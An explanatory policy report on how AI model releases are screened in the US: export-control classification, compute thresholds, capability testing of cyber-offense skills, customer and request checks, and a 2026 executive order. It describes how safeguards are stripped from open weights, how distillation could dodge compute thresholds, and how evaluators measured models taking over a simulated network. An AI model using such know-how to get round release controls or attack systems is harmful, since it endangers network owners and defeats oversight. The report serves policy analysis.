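# Screening the release of AI model weights and API access: control lists, capability gates and customer checks

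## What is being screened, and at what point

Release screening means deciding who may have an AI model, in what form and for what purpose. Governments do part of it through export controls, laws that require companies to get permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The companies that build models do another part by testing them before launch and checking the people who sign up to use them. In the United States, government and company screening began to overlap in 2025 and 2026, as officials tried successive ways to decide which models could go to whom.

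A model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training. The weights and the model's architecture (the plan for combining the numbers) together make up the whole working model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the file and run the model, which is then called open-weight. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file on its own servers and offers access through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets customers send text and get text back without having a copy of the weights.

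### A copy and a connection

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. It adds that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

A developer has much more control over a model it hosts than over a copy someone has downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting models into tiers of access, lists what a developer can do with a model on its own servers: watch how people use it, cap the number of requests, spot odd patterns, investigate abuse, cut off an account, improve the safeguards, or shut the model down. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose (fine-tuning), remove its refusals, compress it to run on cheaper machines,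 build it into a program that acts by itself, and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out. An API provider can also label the model's output with a watermark, but someone running a private copy can leave the watermark off, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

Terms of use do little to fill the gap. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's terms prohibited.

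Open weights still have many benefits. The MAIAM proposal, which would keep the most capable models closed, lists several: people can run open models privately on their own machines, adapt them to languages and fields that big firms neglect, reproduce research, audit the models independently, and avoid depending on a handful of suppliers. Developers can also choose a level of access between fully closed and fully open. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from models a company uses only internally, through hosted and API access, to a full release of weights, data and code. *Beyond the Binary* proposes intermediate arrangements that biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank already use, which admit only vetted researchers and hold them to security standards.

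The contrast is easy to exaggerate, though. An API provider can refuse further requests, but it cannot take back answers it has already given, and it can cut off a bad customer only if it detects them.

### How an export-control decision works

The US system for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses rests on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the Commerce Department, administers. Under BIS's *Part 732*, the guide to using the regulations, an exporter's obligations depend mainly on four facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (There is a fifth, which concerns people who finance or ship things for weapons projects.)

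The exporter starts with the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and most entries describe an item by its technical characteristics. Exporters may classify their own products, but they are responsible for any mistakes. They may also ask BIS, which must answer. A product that falls under the regulations but matches no entry gets the label EAR99.

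Every entry on the control list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter next checks those reasons against the destination country in a table called the Country Chart. An X in the cell means that the shipment needs a licence from BIS, unless a licence exception applies. An exception lets the exporter ship without applying if the shipment meets stated conditions.

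An exporter has to check the remaining two facts, the user and the use, even when a product is on no list. BIS can bar a person from receiving any US exports, and it forbids some uses of any product, including weapons proliferation. These end-user and end-use controls also apply to EAR99 items, and licence exceptions generally do not lift them. BIS can also notify a single company, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter, that it now needs a licence for specified transactions.

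The deemed export rule also matters a great deal for AI. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is deemed to have exported it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, the rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, or releases of object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A release occurs only when the foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or source code, or receives it in speech or writing.

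A foreign engineer who handles a model's weights at a US laboratory fits this description fairly well, provided the weights are a controlled item. An API customer fits it badly because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes, the customer receives only an answer and never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

The other rule excludes published information from the system. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), treats unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. The exceptions, which don't mention AI models, cover some encryption software and files that a 3D printer or machine tool can turn directly into gun parts.

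The effect is odd. If a company sends a controlled file privately to one foreign customer, it may need a licence, but once the company has put the same file on the open internet the file is no longer subject to the regulations. (The wording does leave some room for argument. Developers who let anyone download a model but forbid them to pass it on have arguably kept a restriction on its dissemination.)

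### Three decisions that people run together

"Controlling a model" can refer to any of three decisions: how to classify the model under the rules, whether to release it and through which channel, and, for each transaction, whether to clear that customer for that use. Different people make these decisions at different times, using different evidence.

An invented model, Osprey, shows how they come apart. Its developer, a US company, has just finished training it.

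The company first classifies the weights. At the end of November 2026, it finds no entry for model weights on the control list. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed the only one, ECCN 4E091, on 19 November. Unless another entry describes Osprey, it is EAR99. The company has not yet asked who wants the model. It will not need to classify Osprey again until the model or the list changes.

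Suppose the company's tests before release show that Osprey is very good at finding exploitable flaws in other people's software. The EAR99 label doesn't reflect this ability, because it means only that no control-list entry fits. The company could post the weights publicly, which would put them outside the regulations under the published-information rule. It could also open an API to the public. It chooses a more cautious approach, giving the public an API with the hacking abilities blocked, giving vetted security firms an unblocked version, and letting a few large customers apply for a copy of the weights.

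A bank in Singapore asks for a copy of Osprey. Because Osprey is EAR99, the company can skip the Country Chart, but it still has to find out whether BIS has barred the bank from receiving US exports and what the bank plans to do with the model. Meanwhile, a security consultancy in Ohio opens an account for the unblocked version, and the company confirms that the firm exists and that its owners are who they claim to be. On Monday the consultancy asks Osprey to look for weaknesses in a client's network, and on Thursday somebody using the same account asks for a way into a hospital's patient records. Even a properly done customer check could not have caught this, so the company also needs a request check, which assesses each prompt and answer as it passes.

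BIS's procedures separate the first and last of these decisions. A company that asks BIS for a classification receives only that. Whether a sale needs a licence for a particular use, user or destination is a separate enquiry, and the answer does not commit BIS to granting a licence later. Public argument separates the decisions less carefully. "It's only EAR99, so it is fine to release" treats the classification as a decision about release, and "they released it, so anyone may buy it" treats the release as a decision about who may buy.

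### Two kinds of error

Any check can fail in two ways. A false positive is a harmless case that the check stops, such as a safe model that its developer withholds or an honest customer who is refused. A false negative is a harmful case that the check lets through. Making a check stricter produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, so whoever sets it has to decide how many false positives to accept for each false negative avoided. That number should be quite different for weights and for API access.

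A developer makes a single decision about whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose the model has probability *p* of being dangerous, publishing a dangerous model does harm *L*, and withholding a safe one forgoes benefit *B*. Publishing is then the better bet only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the developer should publish only when it puts the chance of danger below 1 per cent. There is a further reason for caution, because a developer who withholds a safe model by mistake can publish it next year and lose a year's benefit, but one who publishes a dangerous model by mistake cannot recall the weights.

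This argument for caution has a weakness in *L*, which should count only the harm that the release adds. If an equally capable model is already free to download, *L* may be close to zero, and the same formula then favours publishing.

API access involves millions of small decisions, most of which the provider can revisit. When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can stop mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly stops one in a thousand of the rest. Every day it stops 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of the requests it stops are harmless. Each mistake does little damage, because the user can rephrase or complain.

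Letting the five harmful requests through is also easier to correct than a bad release of weights, since the provider may still find the account and close it. The provider should do so, because people try again. If each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who made fifty attempts would have about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if a request has already produced a working attack on a hospital, closing the account does not undo that.

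Providers can also create false positives on a large scale by cutting off all users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled two models for everyone after a Commerce Department directive in June 2026, because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. The department lifted the order within three weeks, and the company began to restore access (Frenkel and Swanson, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*).

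### Four positions

Supporters of a control list want the government to publish technical thresholds so that developers can work out in advance whether a model needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could do this through a temporary entry on the existing list. Supporters of capability gates would test what a model can do and tie its release to the results; the MAIAM proposal, for example, rules out open weights for its top tier. Others would screen users and uses instead of models, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says policymakers are already moving in that direction. Sceptics answer that substitutes defeat any gate. They can cite National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, which contrasts leading American models,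 which their developers can cut off, with leading Chinese ones, which anybody can download and host anywhere.

Part of the disagreement is about whether export-control law covers a model that its developer gives away, or one that customers can only query remotely. The rest is mostly about what works, including whether thresholds or tests identify the dangerous models and how much the sorting depends on the judgement of a few experts. People also disagree about whether companies can check customers and requests quickly and accurately enough to justify blocking some harmless ones, and how soon after one developer withholds a model a comparable one becomes available from another.

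## The case for a control list with technical thresholds

A control list lets a company find out whether a model is controlled before training or releasing it. Anthropic had already deployed both of its models when the Commerce Department's directive arrived in June 2026. If the government had instead published a threshold for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, the company could have checked whether its models would exceed it before training began. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that put model weights on the US control list, relies on the fact that developers of advanced models fix a "compute budget" at the outset. They can therefore classify a model months before there is anything to test.

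A list is also public, and it applies the same threshold to every company, whether or not the government likes that company. Developers well below the threshold have nothing to file, and those above it have short forms to complete. BIS estimated that a licence application would take about half an hour to fill in, not counting any legal work beforehand, and expected its whole rule, which covered chips as well as weights, to add about 800 submissions. An ally can also copy a threshold into its own law without building a testing laboratory or seeing anyone's classified results.

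### Key lengths and chip speeds

Supporters of a list can point to two kinds of product that the United States already sorts by number.

Encryption is one example. ECCN 5A002 covers equipment that keeps data confidential with a symmetric key of more than 56 bits. A symmetric key is a single secret key that both locks and unlocks the data. For methods that rely on the difficulty of factoring a large number, such as RSA, the threshold is 512 bits. Anyone who designs such a product knows its key length. Key length alone doesn't determine whether a product is covered, since the entry exempts smart cards, banking equipment and many other ordinary products, but a manufacturer can check those exemptions too.

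The other is advanced chips. ECCN 3A090.a covers a chip if its total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, is 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 if its performance density is at least 5.92, which catches slower chips that pack their computing power into a small area. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That is about 16,000 each, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so classifying an H100 doesn't require a panel of experts.

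Officials have to keep technical thresholds up to date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first set chip limits in October 2022 and changed the parameters a year later. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it reviews licence applications for some semiconductors. Supporters would say a list should work this way, with officials adjusting the numbers and policies while the structure stays the same.

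The precedents fit model weights imperfectly, though. An engineer can measure a chip's speed or inspect a product's encryption, but nobody can tell from a file of weights how many calculations went into training the model, so a customer or a customs officer has to trust the developer's records. Training compute is also at best a stand-in for what a model can do, whereas key length directly affects how hard a code is to break.

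### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS's entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, took effect on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It covered the weights ("parameters") of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

BIS gave two reasons for choosing that number. Weights of models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would not have worked. Government experts also expected the next generation, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities considerably easier. BIS called compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

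The technical notes set out how to count. A developer includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, but leaves out the work of collecting and cleaning the data. BIS illustrated the sum with a simple network that has *N* parameters:

- Running one piece of training data forward through the network takes 2*N* operations.
- Working backward to adjust the parameters takes another 4*N*.
- Training on *D* pieces of data therefore takes 6*ND* operations.

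The same formula is a common approximation for large language models, with *D* as the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold. One with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over it.

BIS also anticipated that a company could avoid the threshold by training a very large model, using it to write training data, and then training a much smaller model on that data. The smaller model would pick up some of the large model's abilities with a fraction of the compute. So if more than a tenth of the smaller model's training used unpublished data from a single generating model, the developer had to add the operations spent writing the data to the smaller model's count. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished,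 the developer had to add the operations spent training it too. Suppose a company trains a small model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a fifth of that training uses unpublished text from its own private model, which took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The small model's count is then at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, so it falls under the entry even though neither model's own training reached the threshold.

### Two classifications

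The entry did not apply to published weights. Two notes also excluded some closed models above the threshold, and both notes are harder to apply than they seem.

Suppose a software firm downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, trains it further on its own data with another 1.5 × 10²⁵, and keeps the result private. The total is 2.15 × 10²⁶, more than twice the threshold. But the entry covered a fine-tuned version of a published model only if the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the training operations. If the percentage refers to the open model's own training, the firm's allowance is 5 × 10²⁵, and it has used less than a third of that. The firm would not have needed a licence.

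(The entry refers to the training operations "defined in Note 2", and it has two notes with that number, one defining operations and another about the best open model. The firm can ignore the puzzle, because its extra training is below the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵ anyway.)

The size of the allowance also differs between sources. BIS's explanation at the front of the same Federal Register notice gives 2 × 10²⁵ or 25 per cent. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), a law-firm summary, gives 10²⁵ or 10 per cent, which does not match the printed entry. This firm would not need a licence under any of the three versions. If it had added 3 × 10²⁵ operations instead, a reader of the summary would have concluded that it needed a licence, and a reader of the entry that it did not. Such discrepancies weaken the system's chief merit, which is that a company can look up the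 answer.

The exclusion for closed models weaker than the best open one is trickier. BIS reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a closed model if a better one is free to download. The entry, however, defined "weaker" by training compute. It excluded a closed model if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model's scores on widely used benchmarks.

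Suppose the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and a company has a closed model that took 1.8 × 10²⁶. The closed model used less compute but could still need a licence, because the open model's developer may have used more than necessary. If the best published methods would reach the open model's scores with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the closed model exceeds that limit and needs a licence. If they would take 2.5 × 10²⁶, it is excluded. The company cannot tell which case applies from its own records. It could rely on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they had issued any, or it could send BIS a classification request.

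Self-classification worked well for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, published models and light fine-tunes. But if a closed model was above that threshold and might be weaker than the best open model, an official had to decide its classification first.

BIS itself observed that closed developers had private techniques that got more capability out of the same compute. A company with good enough techniques could build a model that beat the best open one while using fewer operations than the published methods would need, and the exclusion would still have covered it.

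BIS also wanted to give companies certainty, so it added that the comparison number should not fall as methods improve. A stronger open model could raise the number permanently, and each such release could have freed more closed models from the licence requirement.

### Who could receive the weights

Weights under 4E091 needed a licence for every destination, including Canada. A licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, largely eased this requirement for close allies. It covered companies with headquarters in the United States or any of 18 other places, among them the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Those companies could receive the weights almost anywhere if they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security conditions. They could not receive them in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

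Everybody else had to apply for a license, and the Federal Register notice is inconsistent about how BIS would review the applications. One passage of BIS's explanation describes a presumption of denial for every application. Another describes a presumption of denial for destinations off the list of allies and of approval for those on it. Under the regulation itself, § 742.6(b)(14), BIS would presume denial if the customer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the listed places. Mondaq's summary starts from destinations instead. If a company headquartered in Brazil wanted the weights for its Frankfurt office, BIS would presume denial under the regulation because Brazil is not on the list, even though Germany is.

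The bank in Singapore that wanted a copy of Osprey would also have struggled to get one. If Osprey had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and no open model came close, the bank would have needed a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Osprey's US developer would not have needed a licence to let one of its foreign engineers work on the model, because BIS waived the deemed export rule for permanent regular employees of companies with headquarters in the listed places.

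BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to some foreign goods made with US technology, to extend the entry to models trained abroad. If a French laboratory trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on chips subject to US export rules, its weights fell under 4E091 wherever it sent them, even if it did the last stage of training on other hardware. BIS expected the rule to cover most of the models that mattered, because it believed that nobody could train a model of that size without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

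### The exemption for published weights

Critics can fairly complain that 4E091 kept the oddity in the published-information rule. Osprey's developer would have needed a licence to send the weights to one bank in Singapore, but not to post them publicly.

BIS gave several reasons for the exemption. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because they had used less compute, and that for the time being the benefits of open release, such as independent research on safety and cyber defence, outweighed the risks. It also generally exempted published material.

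The judgements about how open models compared with closed ones described the market in January 2025, and BIS said it would keep watching. But the exemption had no upper limit or expiry date, so it would also have applied to an open model trained with 10²⁸ operations, unless BIS rewrote the entry first.

A better defence is that the entry addressed theft and diversion, which are separate problems from publication. BIS worried that a terrorist group or a hostile state might obtain a closed model's weights and keep its full capabilities permanently. It wanted US companies to be able to store weights in foreign data centres without losing control of them, so the licence exception depended on security conditions. A company that makes its money by selling access to a model is unlikely to publish the weights just to avoid a licence. This defence seems right, but it doesn't cover a developer that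 always meant to publish.

A government could close the gap by writing an entry without the exemption. The published-information rule already has an exception for some encryption software, which sets a precedent, though the legal and constitutional difficulties are considerable. BIS chose to include the exemption in this entry, and a threshold would work the same way without it.

### Thresholds outside the United States

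The argument that allies can copy a list was not tested. When BIS adopted 4E091, model weights were not on the control lists of the European Union, the United Kingdom or the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of about forty states that agree on which dual-use goods to control. BIS gave regional stability and anti-terrorism as its reasons for the control. The encryption entry also lists national security, the reason usually given for items that Wassenaar members have agreed to control. BIS had acted alone, and it used the foreign direct product rule to reach models trained in countries that had no such control.

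The EU's AI Act of 2024 does set a compute threshold, but for a different purpose. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having high-impact capabilities, and therefore "systemic risk", unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it does not need a licence to send the weights to anyone.

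The two thresholds sort the same models differently. A closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has duties under the EU law, but 4E091 would not have restricted its export from the United States. An open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ was exempt from 4E091, but the EU's duties for systemic-risk models apply to it because the Act's relief for open-source developers does not cover that class. The European threshold shows that a compute threshold can apply to open weights. However, it triggers tests and reports, and a developer that has complied with them may still publish.

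### From adoption to removal

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. According to Mondaq's summary, BIS believed no existing model met the entry's criteria. In the rule's text, BIS said this only about open-weight models, although it also described models trained with 10²⁶ operations as the next generation.

On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that the Commerce Department had begun to rescind the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The department said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports complaints from chipmakers such as Nvidia and from countries that disliked their place in the rule's ranking of more than 100 states. A European Commission spokesperson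 objected that the rule would have reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status". These complaints were about chips and diplomacy. The weights entry was dropped with the rest of the rule, so its removal is poor evidence about whether a threshold for weights would have worked.

Formal removal took much longer. BIS sent a final rule to the White House's regulatory review office in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026); it had earlier described that project as rescinding portions of the 2025 rule. Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to decide whether the May 2025 press release was itself a rule. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to weigh the risks of non-compliance themselves.

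BIS finally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in a new regulation mainly about remote access to chips. BIS released the regulation on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In the regulation, BIS wrote that the 2025 rule "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA).

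This history weakens the claim that a list is predictable. For eighteen months, a company that looked up its model, as supporters of lists recommend, could have found a worldwide licence requirement in the regulations. The government announced only in press releases that it did not intend to enforce the requirement.

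## The case for testing capability before release

Even if BIS had enforced its compute threshold from the first day, the threshold would have measured computation rather than the weapons and cyberattack risks that worried the officials who wrote it. Supporters of capability gates want to test models for those risks directly and let the results determine whether a developer may release them.

Two hypothetical models show the appeal of testing capability. One company trains a small model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly on computer code and records of past break-ins, and the model becomes excellent at hacking. Another company spends 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a model that forecasts the weather. ECCN 4E091 would not have covered the hacking model, but the second company could have needed a licence to send the weather model's weights to Canada. A gate based on a hacking test would stop the hacking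 model and let the weather model through.

A capability gate can also catch improvements that barely change the number of training operations. A model may do much better after a little more training, or when a user lets it work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has seen both.

### How a gate works

The designer of a capability gate starts with a harm and picks a task that someone would have to carry out to cause it. For cyberattacks, a common choice is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests only one skill, and an attacker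 who wants to take over a company's network has to complete dozens of steps in sequence, so AISI used a network takeover as its task.

The designer then needs a test. AISI built one, a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the model starts with a foothold inside it.

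Long chains are hard on unreliable models. If a model got each of the 32 steps right 96 per cent of the time, and the steps were independent, it would finish about 27 per cent of its attempts. At 98 per cent it would finish about 52 per cent. (Real steps are not independent, and a model can often retry one that failed, so this is only a rough guide.)

The designer should then set the threshold, before seeing any results. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack when AISI first tested it in 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of Mythos Preview), which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How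 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

AISI did not attach a release rule to these scores. The table applies two invented ones.

| Model | Complete attacks | Restrict after one completion | Restrict at half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Release | Release |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Restrict | Release |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Restrict | Release |
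| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Restrict | Restrict |

A 30 per cent chance of success per attempt falls below a threshold of one half, but ten independent attempts give about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts add up in the same way against a request filter. A lower threshold is better if failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker, but it may be too cautious if the first failure would alert the victim.

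The two Mythos results are also good evidence against relying on training compute. The completion rate doubled between the two versions, but the number of training operations would have barely changed unless Anthropic did an enormous amount of extra training. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimate of what the best models can do. Developers who keep training a model after testing it therefore have to test it again.

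The tester must also get the model to do its best, which researchers call elicitation. Refusals are the first obstacle. In OpenAI's own tests, its public model GPT-5.6-Sol responded to only 1.5 per cent of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for defenders, responded to 95 per cent (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Someone who tested only the public version would mostly learn how often it refuses. For this reason AISI and its US counterpart had the system-level safeguards switched off when they tested American closed models, as The Decoder reports.

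The other obstacle is the token budget for each test. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A test with a small budget could therefore make a dangerous model look harmless. A threshold for training compute doesn't account for these gains, because they come from compute used after training.

Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, restrict it or withhold it. That decision should depend on the release channel as well as the test score. Suppose Osprey finishes the simulated attack 4 times out of 10 with its safeguards off. Its developer might still offer a public API if the safeguards work, because the developer keeps control of them. It should not publish the weights on the same evidence, because anyone who downloads them could remove the safeguards.

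The simulation is easier than a real attack on a careful company. It has no defenders fighting back, and the model pays no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. A failure can mislead too. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and so revealed little about its industrial skills. (The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.)

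Tests also become less useful as models improve. By the time of the Decoder's report, four publicly available closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them six or seven times in ten, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. AISI expects that networks without defences will stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and it is building harder ones. The numbers in control lists need updating too, but changing a number takes much less work than building a new simulated network.

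### The developers' own gates

The largest developers already gate their own releases. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for hacking. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations.

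A model reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the High capability level. It also needs them during development if the model reaches Critical, because a stolen or malfunctioning model could cause harm before launch. Axios reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6-Cyber had reached only High, unlike Astra, another OpenAI model.

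Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known types of weapon and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It crosses CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, produce novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

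For models that may have crossed CB-1, Anthropic blocks dangerous requests with automatic filters and guards the weights against theft. CB-2 requires stronger protection because it concerns people who are better equipped. Anthropic must manage the risk if a model crosses either threshold, and the company itself judges whether its protections are good enough to go ahead.

These thresholds describe the feared harm much more directly than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations does, but they are harder to apply because none of them contains a number. A model could finish The Last Ones in every attempt without meeting the first part of OpenAI's definition of High, since a network with no active defenders is arguably not a "reasonably hardened" target. OpenAI, which wants to sell the model, has to decide how much that result counts. A government gate would at least give that decision to people who aren't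 selling the model.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump ordered a voluntary version of such a gate on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). In section 3, he gave three departments 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

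The benchmark is to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Read literally, this lets the director set the threshold. A law-firm note on Mondaq interprets it as also giving the director the final say on which models meet the threshold. The director probably needs both powers for the system to work.

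The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify under the order, though Anthropic's gate would catch it.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality and security, and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models.

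Developers had resisted a longer review. An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The article also cites reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the process mandatory.

The order's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes companies sharing models before their release to the public. Suppose Osprey's developer plans to give vetted security firms access on 1 October and the public access on 1 November. If it offers the government the full 30 days, it must provide access by 1 September. Counting back from the public launch would instead give a deadline of 2 October.

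Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* also points out that Trump set no limit on how long the trusted partners may have exclusive access to the model. The government and a developer could agree never to release it more widely.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI went through something like this process before the framework existed. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had asked it to do this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events.

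The framework followed in August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official saying it "was complete by the deadline" and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said officials did not plan to publish it.

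Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either quality. During the 30-day review, which would involve officials from several offices, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The administration encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense given how much Mythos Preview changed between checkpoints.

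The framework excludes open models, even though nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. It does so partly because the administration supports open models and partly because it had no prospect of persuading Chinese developers to submit theirs voluntarily. But the exclusion also means that an American developer could train a model that would be covered if it were closed, publish the weights, and never fall under the review.

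The government also needs people who can run tests. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The NSA has far greater resources but does not publish its methods.

CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet released the framework, and it was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). No public version seems to have appeared since.

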